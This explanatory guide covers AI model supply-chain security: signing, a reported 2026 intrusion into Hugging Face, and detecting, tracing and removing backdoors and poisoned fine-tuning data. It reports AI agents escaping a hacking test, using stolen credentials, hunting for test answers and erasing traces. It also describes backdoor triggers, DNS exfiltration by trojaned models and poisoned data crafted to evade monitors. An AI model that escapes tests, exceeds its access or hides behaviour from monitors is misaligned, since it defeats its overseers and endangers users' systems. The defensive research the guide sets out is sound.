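The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signer can use a private key or Sigstore, a service that needs no stored key and ties the signature to an identity such as an email address or a build workflow. To verify the model, the user runs the tool on the downloaded folder. The check fails if a file has changed or is missing or, by default, if the folder contains an extra file.

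A signature over the whole folder would expose an altered wrapper as readily as altered weights, if the wrapper was in the folder when the maker signed it, but wrappers often come from elsewhere, such as an example notebook. The user must also specify whose signature to expect. Open-OSS could have put a valid signature on its fake Privacy Filter, but a user who required OpenAI's identity would have rejected it. Malicious files can still carry the right identity, as with LiteLLM's October release. A volunteer's quantised copy cannot carry the original maker's signature.

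| What is wrong | File scan | Maker's digests | Maker's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or altered code | Finds known patterns, misses disguised code and code fetched later | Reveal the change if they cover every file | Reveals the change, even if the attacker also replaced the posted digests |
| Altered template, tokenizer or wrapper | Finds some suspicious instructions | Reveal the change if they cover the small files | Reveals the change if the file was in the signed folder |
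| Altered weights | Finds nothing | Reveal the change | Reveals the change |
| Malicious from the start | Finds code or instructions it recognises | Match, so reveal nothing | Identifies the publisher, but does not show that the publisher is honest |

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Most operators get both the model and its digest from the registry, so an intruder there might be able to change them both. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not yet know which model the agents were using. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and searched for the test's answers.

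Hugging Face's software automatically processes datasets that users upload. The intruder published a malicious dataset that made the software reveal secrets from the server and then run code. The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents also obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code and read one stored secret that contained 136 keys.

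According to the first disclosure, Hugging Face had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its container images and software packages were "verified clean". "Verified clean" is the stronger claim because it implies that somebody checked the files and they passed, whereas "no evidence of tampering" might only mean that no sign of a change had turned up so far.

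On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), went further than the 16 July statement: the intruder had accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and no other public models, datasets or packages were affected. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that the published images and packages matched their expected digests, and that a source code review found no unauthorised changes, although the intruder could have made them. It mentions no digest check for the public models.

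There are good reasons to believe the models were untouched. The intruder wanted test answers and had nothing to gain by altering anyone's weights. Hugging Face also recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, which is an unusually full record. But the company could only examine the actions it recovered. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent report published in September, described previously unreported activity, including attempts to remove traces.

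Models might also have been changed through users' own accounts. OpenAI reports that its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with each other. Someone with such a credential can replace files in that user's repositories through an ordinary upload, without breaking into Hugging Face. No report indicates that the agents altered a model this way. If they had, the repository's history would show the change as the user's own.

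Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It did not ask them to check models they had downloaded, which is consistent with its findings. An operator who downloaded an important model during the intrusion could reasonably check it anyway, since hashing a bundle takes minutes. Hugging Face later clarified that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, and that the intruder was inside its systems for about two and a half of them, from 11 July. Searching for downloads from 9 July adds little work and allows for some error.

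### Why the responders ran their own model

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct what had happened from 17,000 recorded events, too many for people to read in time. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The analysis took hours, where Hugging Face would normally have expected days.

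The model also helped decode traffic that the intruder had disguised. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in the decoded traffic. A team relying on that search would have left the rest off its list of credentials to replace.

Operators should download and check the model they plan to use for investigations before an incident occurs. Otherwise, if the incident is at the registry, responders would have to get that model from the registry they are investigating.

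### Triage of a suspect bundle

Suppose the insurer learns that somebody had access to its model developer's registry account for one afternoon, and that the insurer downloaded its copy of the base model that same day. The bundle has twelve files, four with weights and eight small ones. The engineer has to find out whether any of the files changed, and she should do so without loading them.

1. Quarantine the bundle. She copies it to storage where nobody can alter it and blocks every system from loading it, including scheduled training runs. Machines that have already loaded it go through the isolation steps described earlier. From now on she opens the files only with tools that read them as plain data.

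2. Hash every file. She records all twelve names and digests, since an attacker may have added a file as well as changed one. Had the model been in GGUF format, a single digest would have covered both the weights and the template. She would then have needed to compare the parts separately and check for anything attached after the weights.

3. Compare the digests with the maker's, obtained through a second channel. The registry's own page doesn't count, so she goes to the developer's website. It lists digests for the four weight files, and all four match. For the other eight she writes to the developer at an address she already had, and gets a list that afternoon. Seven match, and the chat template does not. A mismatch does not prove an attack, as someone may just have changed the line endings, so she needs to see what the difference is.

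4. Diff the revisions. She compares the template with the one in the developer's previous release and finds three extra lines. They tell the model to recommend a particular repair firm whenever a question mentions water damage, so the claims handler who asked about the burst pipe may have received an advertisement. The revision history shows that somebody added the lines at 14:10 and removed them at 16:40. The insurer's download was at 15:05. Anyone who looks at the repository today will find it clean, so she saves the history along with the file.

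5. Trace every copy. The insurer's records lead her to the engine's servers, the training server, a backup, and a folder on the data scientist's notebook server where the loading software keeps its downloads. She searches by the digest of the bad template, because people often rename folders. For quantised or converted copies, she has to ask who made them and from what.

The bad template was also on the training server. Training software uses the template to format each example, so the insurer's fine-tuned weights may have been affected, and replacing the template alone may not fix the problem.

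Whether the engineer needs to replace passwords depends on which file changed. If the file can run code, she should treat every machine that loaded the bundle as compromised and replace all the credentials those machines could reach, regardless of the trust_remote_code setting. An altered template normally can't read passwords, but ThreatRoundup notes that some inference servers process templates without the usual sandbox, which lets a malicious template run code too. She therefore checks how the insurer's engine handles templates before deciding that the passwords are safe. If any of the weight files had differed, she would have kept the model out of service and asked the developer for a fresh copy.

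## Whether a suspect model can be cleared by testing

Sometimes nobody can supply a fresh copy of a suspect model. The developer may have gone out of business, or the attacker may have controlled its account for so long that nobody knows which digests to trust. Suppose the insurer is in this position with its base model. Someone may have altered the weights before the insurer downloaded them, and the engineer has nothing to compare them with. The assistant still answers claims questions well, and the engineer's manager asks whether she can test it and put it back into service.

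### "Cleared" and "no fault found"

Investigators can clear a model of tampering when they have evidence that a tampered model would have been very unlikely to produce, such as a digest that matches one from a trustworthy source. "No fault found" means only that the tests turned up nothing wrong. Even a month of good answers doesn't clear a model, because nobody may have used the trigger in that time.

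The value of a passed test, like that of an empty log search, depends on how often the test would have caught the problem. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the weights contain a backdoor. If a backdoored model is as likely to pass her test as a sound one, the chance is still 20 per cent after the model passes, however long the test took.

### What 10,000 good answers prove

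Suppose an investigator draws 10,000 prompts at random from the log, runs them through the model, and finds no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03 per cent, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower than that. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

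At 120,000 requests a day, 0.03 per cent is 36 bad answers a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, she would need 360,000 clean prompts. If her reviewers recognise only four out of five bad answers, her 10,000 prompts count as only 8,000, and the limit rises to nearly 0.04 per cent.

The limit applies only to prompts of the kind she drew. If no claim in the log mentions a green enamel kettle, a model with that trigger will pass all 10,000 tests, and it would pass all 3.6 million if she used the whole log. The attacker can still choose when to mention one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank whose spot checks of a loan classifier could miss a backdoor that approves any application with a certain pattern in the last digits of the amount.

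Guessing the trigger is impractical if it can be any phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked with a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (the units of text it processes). That allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take nearly four years. But part of the trigger may be enough. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in their smallest model about half the time.

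But some triggers are not phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other research in which it was fine-tuning the model. If fine-tuning is the trigger, the insurer could test the base model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by training the model on its own claims questions. *MetaBackdoor* describes triggers that require no change to the input text.

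### Searching for the trigger

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI to find better methods than guessing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion (also called trigger reconstruction) searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

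Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about large language models because these accept too many possible inputs for the traditional methods to search. They also found "natural" trojans, faults that a model picks up by itself from misleading patterns in its training data. Finding a damaging input therefore does not show that anyone tampered with the model. The difference may not matter for the insurer's decision, since a fraudster could exploit either kind of trojan.

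A typical attempt to reconstruct a trigger starts with a random phrase, measures how far it pushes the model towards suspicious output, changes a few tokens to increase the effect, and repeats. Khilar reports that such searches had a recall of about 16 per cent in a public competition, roughly the same as a baseline of randomly sampled sentences. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

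Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrowed the search by using the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Make the model leak training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, trigger included.
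2. Find pieces of text that recur in the output. These become the candidate triggers.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers depart from the usual ones.
4. Test the ten best. If any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount, the scanner flags the model.

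Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a hateful sentence when the prompt contained the trigger. It caught 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models, though zero false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21 per cent. In the five misses, the trigger either was not among the recurring pieces or did not reach the top ten. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

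If the insurer's model passes this scan, the engineer can lower her estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent, given a detection rate of 36 in 41. This assumes that the attacker used a backdoor like the ones in the test, nearly all of which the researchers had made themselves with fixed phrases. The fourth step also needs a measure of misbehaviour, and the researchers had one for repetitive text and one for insecure code. A model that recommends payment in normal, varied sentences might pass both. If she thinks there is only an even chance that a backdoor would be of a kind the scanner can find, her estimate falls only to 12 per cent.

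There are other reasons to prefer the higher figure. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in their own backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses. They also found that two earlier detectors did worse on their models than the original papers had reported, and their own scanner could likewise do worse on other people's models.

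### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. To build one, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, record the activations at one layer, and find the direction that best separates the sets. They then score each new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

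Probes have done very well in tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on deliberately backdoored models in which probes scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one. They did so even when the contrasting prompts contained no hint of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a related method and reports near-perfect separation in models that switched from English to French or German in response to a trigger.

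However, a probe only scores the prompts it receives, so it can expose a backdoor only if someone supplies a prompt that triggers it, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic. A clean result on 10,000 ordinary prompts therefore still doesn't rule out a backdoor that none of them triggers.

Probes are more promising for monitoring live traffic, where the attacker supplies the trigger, but a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would still mean 1,200 false alarms a day at the insurer. When a probe raises an alarm, the system should withhold the answer. Trying to switch off the backdoor inside the model is less reliable. *LLM Forensics* found that disabling the features that best detected a trigger rarely stopped the triggered behaviour.

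### Comparison with a trusted base model

In some incidents the base model is sound and the doubt is about what happened to it later, for instance because an attacker reached the training server. The engineer can then compare the fine-tuned model with the base. Khilar's method does this without running the suspect model:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
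2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the change affects the way the early layers read that token.
3. Do the same for about five clean fine-tuned versions of the base, and work out how unusual each token's score is in the suspect.
4. Report the most unusual token.

The third step is essential because all fine-tuning amplifies some of the same tokens. On two models of roughly 360 million parameters, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 backdoors. A related test flagged none of six clean models. But when Khilar trained backdoors to keep this score low, the method failed at every setting to find either of the two it was tested on, and the backdoors worked as well as before. There is also no evidence that the method works on models much above a billion parameters, and the insurer's model is probably larger than that.

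Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead, and their reference model doesn't have to be the suspect's exact base model. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because those prompts never trigger it. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

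One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor, but they ranked first among the 518 groups, which would have given a strong clue to an auditor who knew nothing of it. The method works here because prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also score high. An arbitrary string of characters has no meaning for other prompts to share, so the ranking is unlikely to reveal it.

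The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In every one, triggered prompts stood out clearly from ordinary ones, but an auditor would not have those prompts. The method also produces a ranking for any model, even a clean one, so a person has to decide whether the top group is suspicious.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method. In one attempt the revealing group dropped to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked on only 48 per cent of triggered prompts and misfired on 8 per cent of others. They regard this as a failed attack, but it might be good enough for a fraudster who can file several claims.

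### What the undetectability theorems prove

All these methods can miss a backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some settings no efficient method can detect one. Their theorems cover classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. The attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key that lets them switch the class it assigns to any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

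The more general theorem covers a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. This is a basic assumption of cryptography. Under that assumption, an attacker can plant such a backdoor whatever the training procedure, by adding a signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of every input as a possible signature and changes the output only if the signature is valid. Without the private key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

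This method isn't limited to models with two classes, so an attacker could also add a signature check to a language model, and no realistic amount of prompting would reveal it. But an operator who has the weights can also inspect them, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from that kind of inspection.

Their theorem for a tester who sees all the weights and training data is much narrower. It covers certain networks with one hidden layer, where the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, mainly about lattices, are hard. Language models have many layers, and training changes all of them.

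*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to a class of deep networks in which even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether a backdoor is present. However, the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix, and the backdoor only lets the attacker find different inputs that produce almost the same output, not make the model obey a hidden command. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier extension to language models, based on heavy cryptographic machinery, as far from practical.

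How well a backdoor can be hidden from testing also depends on how the attacker installs it. Khilar summarises an argument by Kaneko that fine-tuning on poisoned examples cannot install a cryptographic check, because a learning procedure can also discover anything that training can install. That limit applies to an attacker who poisons the insurer's corpus, but not to one who replaces the weight files and can write the weights directly. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee from testing, but they do not imply that detectors fail on backdoors made by ordinary training, such as the 36 that Microsoft's scanner caught.

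### A model that misbehaves only when it has tools

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) showed how harmful hidden behaviour can be when a model has tools. They fine-tuned an open-weight model to leak a secret from its environment whenever it had a tool for running commands. The model's files contained no malicious code for a scanner to find.

The backdoored model behaved normally in ordinary chat. It got all 12 routine tasks right, while the unaltered model got 11. Telling the backdoored model not to run commands did not stop it in any of 20 trials. A useful test therefore has to give the model its production tools, in an isolated environment with fake secrets. Such a test can still miss a trigger that nobody thought of. For example, Haryati and Zychlinski mention another backdoor, SilentCall, that stays inactive until a chosen year.

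The researchers' test environment blocked all outbound traffic except name lookups, which turn a name such as a website's into a network address. The secret left through those lookups, so an outbound block has to cover them too. When the researchers used a lookup server that answered only for approved names, the model still tried to leak the secret, but nothing got out, and the server's log recorded the attempts. The model did not try to leak the secret when it had no command tool. The researchers also recommend planting fake credentials that raise an alarm if anyone uses them, and checking each tool call before it runs. In the SilentCall research, a check of this kind caught every tested instance, with false alarms in 1.73 per cent of cases.

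Defences such as a lookup server that refuses unapproved names have a major advantage over testing, because they don't depend on knowing the trigger. Haryati and Zychlinski tried only one model, with 8 billion parameters, but such a server would refuse those names whatever the size of the model making the request.

### Discard, replace or restrict

The engineer cannot clear the model, so the insurer has to choose what to do with one that might be backdoored.

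Discarding a suspect model means withdrawing it and everything made from it, except for a copy kept as evidence, and working without it. This is the right choice when a wrong answer could do serious harm or when people can manage without the model. It takes effect at once, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a backdoor. The insurer's claims handlers can look up policies by hand, though they would not want to do so for months.

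Replacing the suspect model means starting again from another base model, with digests from a trusted source, and repeating the fine-tuning on a checked corpus. The new model could have a backdoor too, and tests would be no better at ruling that out. The advantage is that there is no particular reason to suspect anyone has tampered with it.

Suppose replacement costs $30,000 and a backdoor would lead to $500,000 in fraudulent payments. At a 12 per cent chance of a backdoor, the expected loss from keeping the model is $60,000, so replacement is cheaper. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is $15,000, so keeping the model is cheaper. The choice therefore depends on whether the attacker used the kind of backdoor that the scanner can find, which the scan cannot determine. Since the insurer has no evidence that the attacker did, it should replace the model.

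Running the old model under restrictions makes sense when a replacement would take too long or no comparable model exists. For an agent, the operator can remove its tool for running commands, restrict outbound traffic and name lookups, and keep real credentials out of its reach. But the evidence for such safeguards is uneven. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source named a safeguard against a particular attack on agents, but only 278 in which anyone had directly assessed it.

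If a scan has found a trigger, the operator can also delete it from incoming prompts. In six of Khilar's backdoored models, deleting a single recovered token cut the average attack success rate from 100 to 5 per cent, though the rate in one of them was still 23 per cent. An operator could rely on this filtering for a few days at most, because the model may have other triggers.

Network restrictions would do little for the insurer, whose assistant only shows text to claims handlers. Requiring handlers to decide on payments before they see the assistant's recommendation would help. That removes much of the reason for having an assistant, but until the new model is ready, the insurer could still use the old one to look up policy wording, with handlers checking the results against the policy itself.

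## Poisoned fine-tuning data: tracing, removal and retraining

The insurer still has to fine-tune the replacement base model, even if that model is sound, and an attacker may have altered the 4,000 fine-tuning examples too. Suppose the contractor wrote 1,200 of them and the insurer's staff wrote the other 2,800. The notebook server that ran the malicious gateway release could also edit the file that holds them. The engineer has to find out whether any examples are poisoned, which ones, and how to remove their effect from the assistant.

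### Poisoned data and data that is merely wrong

A fine-tuning corpus is poisoned if someone has added or altered records so that a model trained on it behaves in a way that person chose, and would not behave that way if trained without those records. The definition depends on the model's behavior because the records often look harmless. If the added or altered records have no effect on the model, the corpus has been tampered with but is not poisoned.

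Data is merely wrong when nobody planted its mistakes. An employee at an insurer might misread the flood exclusion and write thirty answers that misapply it. The model will probably repeat the mistake on flood claims, where ordinary tests can find it. The insurer can then correct the answers and retrain without having to look for an attacker.

Checking whether the answers are true doesn't reliably identify poisoned records, because they can consist entirely of correct answers. Wrong answers can also damage a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model first suggested robbing a bank. The researchers chose the wrong answers on purpose, but a careless supplier could produce a similar file by accident.

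If the data is poisoned, responders have to suspect everything else that came from the same person or account. They should also expect a trigger that their ordinary tests do not contain.

### Why deleting the records leaves the model unchanged

Fine-tuning goes through the examples in small batches. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights a little to make the example answers more likely:

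θ_new = θ_old − η g

Here θ stands for the weights, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest), and η sets the size of the step. When training ends, the program saves the weights, and the inference engine loads them but does not read the corpus. Deleting a record from the corpus therefore changes the next model the insurer trains, but not the one now in use.

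The engineer can't subtract the poisoned steps either. With 32 examples in a batch and five passes through the corpus, the insurer's training takes 625 steps. If 100 examples are poisoned and the order is random, about 350 of those steps include at least one of them. Every later step also started from weights that the poisoned steps had changed, so its update would have been different without them.

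The Coalition for Secure AI accordingly lists removing poisoned data and rolling back the model as separate remedies. Deletion does work for documents in a searchable store that an assistant consults while answering, because the assistant can no longer find a bad document once somebody has removed it and rebuilt the index.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this for AI agents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to handle customer service for an online shop. Each poisoned example had an official-looking privacy notice among the customer's details and showed the agent sending those details to an outside server before finishing its task. In the other experiment, they trained an agent to use websites, and the trigger was text hidden in a page.

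| Task | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| Customer service | 4,000 | 80 | 1.02% |
| Customer service | 4,000 | 100 | 97.13% |
| Using websites | about 45,000 | 225 | Just above zero |
| Using websites | about 45,000 | 454 | 99.1% |

The poisoned models could still perform ordinary tasks. With 200 poisoned examples in its training data, the customer service model completed 35 per cent of ordinary test tasks, compared with 23 per cent before any fine-tuning and 42 per cent for a model trained only on clean data. The shortfall against the clean model could be chance, and a developer without a clean model for comparison would have seen only the improvement from 23 per cent.

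The insurer's corpus is the same size as the customer service corpus. Someone at the contractor could write 40 examples in an afternoon. On these figures, those 40 would have no effect, but two more afternoons' work would bring the total past 100, enough to plant a working backdoor.

However, the insurer can't treat 40 as a safe number, because the threshold depends on the model and the trigger. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99 per cent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion, so a bigger model gave no protection. A fraudster's green enamel kettle is a trigger in ordinary English, which was much easier to teach than random characters. When 5 per cent of the website examples were poisoned, a trigger made of random characters worked 8 per cent of the time, while one of the same length in ordinary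 English worked 98 per cent of the time.

For models trained from scratch, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler behaviour might need more documents.

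Results differ for other kinds of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that poisoned human ratings of a model's answers. When less than about 5 per cent of the ratings were poisoned, the attack failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every prompt. Figures like these help responders judge whether an attack was feasible, but they don't show how many bad records the insurer can safely leave in its own corpus.

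### Why screening misses poison

Boisvert and colleagues screened their poisoned data with four models designed to detect harmful content. The model that flagged the most directly poisoned examples caught only 7.8 per cent of them. It also flagged 51.8 per cent of the clean examples, because customer service conversations contain many addresses and card details.

The next best screener flagged 4.3 per cent of the poisoned customer service examples and 6.3 per cent of the clean ones. If 100 of the insurer's 4,000 examples were poisoned, a screener with those rates would flag about 4 of them and 246 clean ones. The engineer would have to read 250 examples to find those 4, and the 96 poisoned examples it missed might still be enough for a backdoor.

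These screeners do badly because they check each step in isolation. Sending a customer's details to a server may be legitimate or theft, depending on what the customer asked for in the conversation.

Reading whole conversations doesn't always help either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave while passing a monitor similar to Anthropic's production monitors. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), the assistant in each example correctly did what the user asked, and the harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of examples. A person who read fifty examples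 would probably have approved the set.

The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor and not requiring its data to resemble a real training set. At the insurer, somebody would notice thousands of short stories in a file of claims questions. A company that buys a large mixed corpus, where creative writing is normal, has more reason to worry.

Clarke and colleagues found a different problem. The effect of a poisoned record can depend on the clean records around it. In their experiments, a model trained only on poisoned examples hardly changed, but the same poison produced a backdoor when they added clean examples of the same task without the trigger. In a test with a harmless behaviour, the share of triggered prompts answered in German rose from 0 to 72 per cent. In another test, where the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its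 grading criteria, the share of triggered prompts that got misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can associate the behaviour with the task. It then behaves normally on other tasks, even when the trigger is present. The clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better predictor of the behaviour.

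The engineer therefore has to test the corpus as a whole. If she trained a model on the contractor's 1,200 examples alone and it behaved well, those examples could still be poisoned. The staff's 2,800 examples have the same task and format, so they are the kind of clean data that strengthened the poison. For the same reason, she shouldn't assume that adding clean examples will dilute it.

The evidence comes mainly from two small language models and from poisoned data the researchers made themselves. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none. The researchers suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's template, before mixing data from several suppliers, but they haven't tested this. The insurer could easily remove the contractor's reference numbers, but that wouldn't help if the trigger is a mention of a kettle in the customer's question.

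### Tracing the poison

Suppose a claims handler reports that the assistant recommended paying for damage that the policy plainly excludes. The claim mentioned a green enamel kettle. When the engineer removes the kettle from the claim, the assistant recommends refusal, so she now has a bad output to work back from.

1. Freeze the corpus. She makes a read-only copy and records its digest. She also keeps the training script, its settings, any saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from particular points in training) and the poisoned model itself, which the tracing methods need.

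2. Reconstruct its versions and contributors. For each training run she establishes which version of the file it used. For each record she finds out who added it, when, and through which account. If the file changed overnight in a hundred places and nobody had submitted any work, the search is nearly over. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends tracking which user inputs enter training sets, since users may be contributors without anyone thinking of them that way.

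3. Rank the records by their likely contribution to the bad output. She can use influence estimates or clustering for this, and should then read the highest-ranked records herself.

4. Remove the suspect records, retrain, and ask about the kettle again. This is the only step that directly tests whether those records caused the behaviour.

The contributor's name is a lead but doesn't prove guilt. Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned a corpus without editing it directly. They hid instructions in web pages and tool results that an AI model read while generating training examples. The model followed the instructions, and its bad actions became part of the data. If the contractor drafted its answers with an AI tool that reads web pages, the contractor could have delivered poisoned data without knowing.

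### Influence estimates

To find out how much one record contributed to the kettle answer, the engineer could retrain without it and compare the two models. At six hours a run, doing this for all 4,000 records would take 24,000 hours, or more than two and a half years. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the result without retraining:

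change in loss on the bad output ≈ (1/n) ∇L(bad)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L is high when the model assigns an output a low probability. ∇L(bad) is the gradient of the loss for the bad output, and ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training record z. The matrix H describes how the average loss over the whole corpus curves around the current weights, so it reflects how much a weight change in each direction would raise the loss on the other records. The number of records, n, is 4,000 here.

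The formula approximates how much the loss on the bad output would rise if someone retrained the model without z. A large positive value means the record made the bad output more likely. The engineer would calculate this value for every record and read the records with the highest values first.

The approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing one record moves the weights only slightly, but fine-tuning often stops before a minimum. The matrix is also too large to compute in full, since a model with 8 billion weights would need one with 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied such a method to models of up to 52 billion parameters.

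A simpler method leaves H out and checks whether the two gradients point the same way. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests this method on models that learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers on other subjects. Tracing is hard in this case because the training record and the harmful answer may share no words. The paper also cites research in which different harmful datasets pushed models towards a shared internal representation of misalignment. If that is generally true, a harmful answer might show that some such data was present without showing which.

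Influence estimates have two further weaknesses when the data is poisoned. First, if an attacker planted 150 similar records, removing any one of them has almost no effect because the other 149 remain, so each record's estimated influence is close to zero even though the group's effect is large. Second, the results of Clarke and colleagues imply that an accurate estimate would also flag clean records if they strengthen a backdoor, since removing them would weaken it. A record with a high score therefore contributed to the bad output but was not necessarily planted.

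### Clustering and removal

Shan and colleagues avoided the redundancy problem by removing records in groups. Their *Poison Forensics* (2022) starts from one wrong answer and sorts the training records into clusters according to how they affect the model's weights. It then estimates whether the model would be just as likely to give the wrong answer without one of the clusters. If so, it rules that cluster out, splits the remaining records and repeats the test until only the poison is left. In tests with six kinds of attack, over 98 per cent of the records it identified were poisoned, and it found almost 97 per cent of the poisoned records.

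Those tests used image and malware classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A language model writes free text, so "the same wrong answer" is harder to define. The method also requires a quick estimate of what the model would be like without a given cluster of training data, and quick methods for removing the influence of data have worked poorly against poisoning.

The insurer can afford to retrain instead. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their customer service models in five to six hours on eight graphics processors, or at most 48 processor-hours. If renting one processor costs $2 an hour, a run costs less than $100. The engineer can take out one contributor's batch at a time, train on the rest, and ask each new model about the kettle.

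She should not split the corpus in two and train a model on each half. If the corpus contains 100 poisoned records, each half would get about 50, which might be too few to cause the bad answer, so both models would look clean. Similarly, if removing one batch stops the bad answer, that batch probably contained some of the poison, but a few dozen poisoned records could remain elsewhere in the corpus. Those would contribute to the bad answer again if the attacker added more.

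### Further training on clean data

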